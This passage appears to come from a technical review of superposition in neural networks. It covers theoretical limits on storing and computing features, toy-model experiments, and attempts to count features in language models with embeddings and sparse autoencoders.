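Other wirings need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a layer with random weights, to within an error of ε, if the layer has about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The readout adds the activations of neurons that the two features push in the same direction and subtracts the activations of those they push in opposite directions. These contributions cancel on average unless both features are active. Finding "A and B" with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network computes this AND for a purpose, since a probe would also find it in a random layer.

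Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how large the stored vector must be if each AND has its own threshold unit that reads the vector directly. For random directions and random sets of k active features, all the ANDs are correct with high probability once d exceeds about

k · (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))².

The same expression without the 3 gives the number of dimensions needed to recover the features themselves. For k = 25 and m = 390,625, the formulas give about 4,000 dimensions for the ANDs and 1,450 for the features. The ANDs need more because a single threshold has to separate the sum of the two weakest active readings from the sum of the strongest active reading and the strongest false one. As with storage, a guarantee for every input requires d to grow as k² log m.

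These formulas are exact only in the limit of large k, but they suggest that 4,096 dimensions hold enough information to compute any of 76 billion ANDs. Each AND still needs its own unit. Li and colleagues also point out that a later layer has to store the outputs it reads, and 25 active inputs produce 300 active ANDs. A network that kept all of them would store 12 times as many active features after one step as before it.

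### Cleaning up between layers

Even when few features are active, a deep network has to stop errors from growing. Separating inputs with a feature from inputs without it is not enough. Hänni and colleagues give the example of points in a square, where one feature is present in the right half and another in the top half. For each feature, a straight line separates the points that have it from those that don't, but points on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close together. A ReLU layer can't turn arbitrarily small differences into reliable ones, so no such layer makes the AND of the two features linearly separable. Their constructions therefore keep the error in every reading within a tolerance ε.

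After each layer that computes ANDs, they insert an error-correction layer:

1. It reads each feature with an inner product, which gives its value plus a small error.
2. It adds the reading, with a random sign, to about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons.
3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A combination of eight ReLUs does this, and it removes any error smaller than ⅓.

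Two active features that share a neuron cause no rounding problem, because their sum is still a whole number between −2 and 2. Three or more can exceed that range, but this rarely happens if few features are active. The rounded activities form a new code for the same features, with interference of about √(k/d).

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit with about d^1.5 features in each layer, using two network layers for each circuit layer. The circuit can be very deep, and the result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Their statement leaves out logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch and its supporting material is a draft.

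The exponent 1.5 again comes from the errors that add up in each neuron. With 4,096 dimensions and one active feature, each neuron reads m/64 features, each with an error of about 1/64. If m = d^1.5 = 262,144, the total error is about 1, three times the largest error that rounding can remove. For all the neurons to round correctly, the typical error should be about 1/15, which limits m to roughly 1,200. With these settings, the construction would hold more features than a local code only above about 50,000 dimensions.

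### A limit from description length

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit that no clever wiring can avoid. They consider a fixed network design whose parameters determine which function it computes, and require that it can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs in any order. The proof counts the bits in the parameters:

1. Choose m′ pairs of features. Their ANDs can appear at the m′ outputs in m′! different orders, and each order is a different function.
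2. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob one of these orders, and both know the network's design. Alice sends the parameters. For each pair, Bob runs the network on an input in which only those two features are active and notes which output turns on. This reveals the order.
3. A message with m′! possible values needs log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For almost all orders, the parameters must therefore contain at least that many bits.

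The argument still works if the network gets a fixed fraction, below one half, of these inputs wrong. Alice and Bob then use only a set of orders in which every pair differs on more than twice that fraction of the inputs, and Bob picks the order closest to the network's output. Enough orders remain that the bound still grows as m′ log m′.

A network with a fixed number of d by d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of d² bits. To compute m′ features, it therefore needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer, which limits it to on the order of d²/log d features. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d if the load and the tolerance are fixed.

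For d = 4,096, one weight matrix has 16.8 million weights. At 16 bits each, they can specify an ordering of about 12 million ANDs. The same number of dimensions can store 4.4 × 10^12 features with up to five active at once.

This limit is consistent with the 392 million ANDs in the earlier example, because computing all pairs in a fixed arrangement is a single function. There is nothing to specify, and a short program can generate the random connections. A network has to store more information when it must use particular ANDs in particular ways. Choosing 12 million of the 392 million takes about 78 million bits even if their order doesn't matter, compared with 268 million for a specific order.

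The limit also applies only to the family of functions as a whole, since a particular function may have a short description. A trained language model computes one function, but Adler and Shavit argue that the limit could still matter because the same model design has to be able to learn many functions, depending on the training text. They suggest that training on the same words in different random orders might produce enough different functions for a proof, but they do not give one.

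They also give a construction that comes close to the limit. It computes any list of m′ ANDs without errors, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 leaves the set active only if both inputs are present. The network then averages over each set, writes the results in a new random code and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. Inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) of the ANDs would cause too much interference, so they get separate neurons and codes that several ANDs can share.

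This construction needs fewer neurons than m^(2/3) partly because each feature's code uses only about log m neurons instead of about √d, so each neuron takes input from fewer features and picks up less noise. However, it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by on the order of k · 2^k · log m, and k · 2^k is 10,240 for k = 10. The construction shows that the limit is nearly tight for very sparse inputs but leaves a large gap when more inputs are active.

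### Do trained networks compute this way?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on a task that involved computing ReLU(x) for 100 sparse features. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a mean squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all the features similarly, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

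In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced this advantage to an accident of the network's design. The network represented its inputs as random directions and added them to its output through a path that bypassed the neurons. Because the directions weren't exactly perpendicular, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes features. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and disappeared without it. A network trained with M also lost its advantage after further training without M.

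This is good evidence that the original result did not show computation in superposition. However, Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single training runs and that the full mechanism is still unknown.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the training loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers. With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others, but with the fourth power it computed all 100 about equally well.

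Squared error penalizes the widespread small interference that sharing causes, while fourth powers mainly penalize large errors. Suppose one active feature causes an error of 0.1 in each of the other 99 outputs. The squares of these errors add up to 0.99, almost as much as a single error of 1 from ignoring a feature, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.0099. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a shared solution.

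In the network trained with fourth powers, each feature activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. To test whether a feature's set of neurons identifies it, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons. The second feature then had the largest output in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from the sets of neurons and three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, whereas a network that ignored half the features had 28 times the loss.

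This is much stronger evidence than a low loss alone, because it identifies the code and tests it by intervention. But the network only approximates each function. Shi and colleagues report that its outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The network also has a single layer of neurons and no error correction, so it supports the idea of shared codes more than it supports the full construction of Hänni and colleagues.

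Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to recover reliably with a weighted sum and a threshold. This number fell to 1 with squared error, but with fourth powers it grew from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks widened to 400 neurons. They had predicted 10.8 for the widest networks before training them. However, an untrained code did nearly as well at that width, so the result is better evidence that squared error does harm than that training produces especially good codes.

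Networks trained on ANDs also learn shared codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found codes in the weights of small trained networks that match the ones Adler and Shavit had designed, which assign a set of neurons to each output. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with few hidden neurons to compute all pairwise ANDs. These networks learned a dense circuit with simple binary weights instead of the sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Newgas restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of parameters, so the networks are far from the limit that Adler and Shavit proved.

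## What has been measured in trained networks

Theorems about storage describe what a layer could hold, which may differ from what it learns to hold in training. Elhage and colleagues were the first to show directly that training can produce a layer with more features than dimensions. They trained small networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance.

### Storage in toy models

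Each input x is a list of m feature values. A value is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses the input to d numbers, h = Wx. The network then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the input, in one of two ways:

- The linear network outputs Wᵀh + b, where b is a list of biases.
- The ReLU network outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

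Training minimises the squared error, with a larger weight on the more important features.

With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, then the most important ones. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

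The ReLU lets features share a dimension by removing negative interference. If two features lie in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, errors occur only when both are active.

If two equally important features take values between 0 and 1 and each is active with probability p, dropping one and using the best constant guess in its place gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Having them share a dimension gives p²/3, which is lower whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 5%, sharing is still better if the second feature is only about 3% as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues compared such arrangements by calculation and by training, and found abrupt switches between them.

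### Fractions of a dimension

In another experiment, 400 equally important features had to share 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each one received, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is its direction and the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. The values in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric arrangement.

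| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these groups occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only within their own group. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were common over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model. That seems right, since a similar model by Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes.

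Scherlis and colleagues call the quantity Dᵢ the feature's capacity. Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are identical and report the main result, that the capacities of all features add up to at most d. This doesn't limit the number of features, because each can have a very small capacity. For example, 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a capacity of about 0.13 each.

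Scherlis and colleagues also found that, in their model, whether sharing reduces the error depends on the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average second power. If this ratio is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, features of middling importance can share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a ratio of 1/p, so it can share if it is active less than a third of the time.

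The experiments above used at most a few hundred features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into a stored group and a dropped group, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Above a critical width, the network stored all of them. The critical width grew as k log(m/k), like the number of dimensions needed for ℓ1 minimisation.

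A feature counts as "stored" here if its direction has an appreciable length, which is a weak condition. At the critical width, storing a feature causes about as much error as dropping it. In this example, the approximate formula of Guo and colleagues gives equal errors at roughly 130 dimensions and a tenth of that error at about 1,300. When features differed in frequency, the frequent ones received more room and the rare ones were the last to get any.

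### Overlaps in language models

A language model doesn't come with a list of its features, so Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used tokens as a substitute. The model's last matrix contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its direction with the final activity. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to share at most a few thousand dimensions.

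Liu and colleagues measured these directions in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine between two directions fell roughly as 1/d.

They use this to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model grows. Their toy networks behaved in two ways, depending on how many features they stored:

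- If a network stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how often the others occurred. When the i-th most frequent feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/d^(α−1).
- If a network stored all features, the loss came from squared overlaps and fell as 1/d for a wide range of frequencies.

Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so under the first rule, extra width would bring almost no benefit. After Liu and colleagues subtracted the part of the language models' loss that does not depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as d^(−0.91 ± 0.04), which fits the second rule much better.

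The overlaps are weaker evidence because random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, and the Welch argument shows that no set much larger than d can have a noticeably lower one. The measurement shows that the token directions are not crowded together, but not whether training improved on a random packing.

The match in the loss has another possible explanation, because wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing also contributes to the loss and that they did not study this effect separately. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism remains to be established. Liu and colleagues also take m from the size of the vocabulary, so their study does not measure how many other features a model stores.

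### An estimate from embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how many directions a model has room for. The method starts from the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens at its input:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of embeddings and set the tolerance ε to the mean plus two standard deviations. Guha assumes that pairs above this value are related in spelling or meaning, while pairs below it show how much accidental overlap the model accepts. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, ε is 0.0645.
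2. Generate sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions, and adjust each set to make its largest cosine as small as possible. The results fit m = d · exp(dε²/C), with C about 1.29.
3. Put the model's ε and d into the fitted formula. A version with four adjustable constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

The figure of 40 million is very uncertain. The formula with one constant fits the generated sets almost as well but gives 2.2 billion directions for the same model. Both versions extrapolate from at most 32,000 vectors.

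Known packings exceed the result that Guha calls an upper bound. On the 64 by 64 grid, the Reed–Solomon patterns from polynomials of degree 4 or less give about 1.07 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between any two of them is at most 0.0625, which is within Guha's tolerance.

A more basic problem is that ε is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations in step 1 but the largest cosine in the set in step 2. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, about 2% of pairs exceed the step 1 value, which for 32,000 tokens is more than ten million pairs. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that value is about 0.031 whether there are a thousand directions or a billion, so it can't be used to work out how many fit.

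The same mismatch undermines Guha's claim that trained embeddings are packed more efficiently than random vectors. Guha calculates that only 277 random vectors would fit at a tolerance of 0.0645, compared with the 32,000 token embeddings in Llama 2 7B. But that calculation requires the cosine between every pair of vectors to stay below the tolerance. On the measure from step 1, the model's embeddings overlap about twice as much as random vectors do.

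Across six models with 4,096 dimensions, Guha's estimates range from 1.8 million to 133 million. Guha gives no estimate for another group of models, which have an ε above 0.2. Guha warns that the absolute figures are unreliable and that nobody has shown that features tolerate the same overlap as embeddings.

### What a dictionary counts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for features in the activity of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activity vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients in that sum, which keeps most of them at zero.

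Dictionaries have become large. Guha recounts that Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and the dictionary used in the 2025 study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 million features. But researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, so size alone doesn't measure m.

The number of dictionary entries can overstate the number of features, because a dictionary may split one feature into several. In one case, ten entries represented a single quantity, the character count in a line of text. Some entries are also never used. The number of entries can also be too low, because whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct may contain further features. Researchers call this unexplained part dark matter.

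A good score also does not show that the dictionary's entries are the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A 2025 theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the cases they analysed, the best dictionaries matched the true features only if those features were extremely sparse.

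Published measurements of d, m and k for the same layer are hard to find. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) gives all three for Pythia-410M, an open language model with 1,024 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries at three layers and counted an entry as in use if it was active more than once in 100,000 cases.

| Layer | Entries in use (m) | Entries active together (k) | k · ln(m/k) |
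|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 235 | 1,147 |
| 12 | 28,665 | 218 | 1,065 |
| 16 | 29,169 | 249 | 1,186 |

The values of m are close to the size of the dictionary, so a larger dictionary might well have given a larger m. The values of k depend on the penalty, since a stronger penalty would leave fewer entries active. For layer 8, the paper's text gives a load of about 7,400, some thirty times the figure in its table.

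In theory, the width needed to hold all the features grows as k ln(m/k), multiplied by a constant that depends on the readout and the accuracy required. Sarkar and Deka treat k ln(m/k) itself as the minimum width. Because it slightly exceeds 1,024 at every layer, they infer that even the full model is a little too narrow, but the formula doesn't support that conclusion unless the constant is known.

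They tested the idea by distillation, which means training smaller models to imitate a larger one. They trained five imitations of Pythia-410M, with widths from 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and the final loss fell steadily from 1.32 to 0.59 as width increased. The formula explained 99% of the variation after rescaling and a constant shift, but that fits two parameters to only five points. The imitation as wide as the original still had a loss of 0.59, so width cannot account for nearly half of the narrowest model's loss.

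A weighted sum detected six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French, almost as well in the narrowest model as in the original. Sarkar and Deka suggest that narrow models lose thousands of fine-grained features instead of broad ones, but they did not check this by tracking individual dictionary entries.

### Features that are not single directions

All of these counts assume that each feature has one direction, but Engels and colleagues (ICLR 2025) presented evidence that some features of language models need several dimensions. In their best-known examples, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around a circle.

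The count then depends on what counts as a feature. The seven days of the week could be seven features, one two-dimensional feature, or two numbers that give a position on a circle. Seven separate features would not fit the definition of a packing, which requires nearly perpendicular directions, because seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours. But if only one day is present at a time, a weighted sum with a threshold of 0.8 can still identify it. A packing limit that allows only small cosines would therefore undercount features that never occur together.

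Multi-dimensional features alone do not change the exponential limits much. If every feature took up two directions, a given set of directions would hold half as many features. Shi and colleagues note that nobody knows how common such features are.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for the circles. They could come from correlations between separate features, or the network could be representing a continuous quantity whose values form a circle when plotted.

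To test the first explanation, they trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues on passages from Wikipedia. Each of the 10,000 features was a word, and it was active if the word occurred in the passage. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the learned directions for the months formed a circle that matched these correlations. No two months' directions were perpendicular, but a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in which months were present. In this case the months are twelve separate features, arranged so that each one strengthens the readout of the months it usually occurs with.

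The second explanation applies to networks that need a quantity for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one large American city to another. No pair of cities occurred more than once in the data, so correlations couldn't produce any structure. A linear readout nevertheless recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the embeddings that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. The network thus represents the locations of a thousand cities with two features, latitude and longitude.

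The same holds for circles in networks that add numbers on a clock face. Such a circle has two features, a sine and a cosine, and they fit in two directions, so it isn't superposition. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data, but they leave separating the two kinds in language models to later work.

### Correlated features

The experiments with real text are also evidence against treating interference as random noise. In the original toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that networks place correlated features in perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, the networks place these features close together and eventually merge them into one. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

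In the word network, groups of related words clustered together. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned at 800 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours clusters because relying on the main correlations in the data requires directions whose squared lengths add up to only d, the number of dimensions, while keeping 10,000 features separate and filtering out the interference requires a total of about 10,000.

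In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear readout. That is almost six words per dimension, but some of these words were partly inferred from context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were reconstructed fairly well in ordinary passages but hardly at all when presented alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Whether the network counts as storing "Beatles" therefore depends on whether the test includes unusual inputs, such as the word on its own.

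Correlations between inputs also make the arrangement of directions more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between 30 class directions in ten dimensions across ten training runs. The correlation between two runs' cosines was 0.17 when inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when they were correlated across all classes. Directions in trained networks can therefore be related to which features occur together, which violates an assumption behind the typical-case guarantees.

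### How close trained networks come to the limits

Layer 12 of Pythia-410M allows a rough comparison with the theory. The table gives the load each readout can handle with 1,024 dimensions and 28,665 features, using a tolerance of ½ for the weighted sums.

| Basis of the figure | Features active together (k) |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum per feature, random directions, at most a 1% chance of any error | 8 |
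| One weighted sum per feature, designed directions, every input | 15 |
| Counting bound for binary units | 108 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, random directions, nearly every input | about 145 |
| Measured with the dictionary | 218 |

The measured load is higher than all the other figures. Requiring the values to be non-negative raises the figure for ℓ1 minimisation to about 175, which is still below the measured load. This violates no theorem, because the counting bound doesn't apply to graded activities and the other figures concern accurate recovery. If 218 equally strong features were active in random directions, they would cause interference with a standard deviation of 0.46 in every weighted sum. A threshold of ½ would then misclassify about 4,000 absent features as present.

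The entries in this dictionary are most likely not equally strong features that the next layer reads one by one. About 20 entries dominate, and strength drops steeply after roughly the 3,000th. The network could tolerate large errors in the weak entries, and some of these entries may be fragments of other features.

At least in wider layers, the total number of features is much further from its limit than the number active at once. With 218 features active in 4,096 dimensions, ℓ1 minimisation could recover typical active sets from about 50 million random directions. With 20 active, it could do so from around 10^48. By comparison, the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 million entries. No model is known to have reached a storage limit, because nobody has measured how many features one really has or how many are active at once. But a layer would reach its limit on simultaneous features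 long before it ran out of directions. The limit on computation may matter sooner, because one weight matrix at this width can specify an ordering of only about 12 million ANDs.
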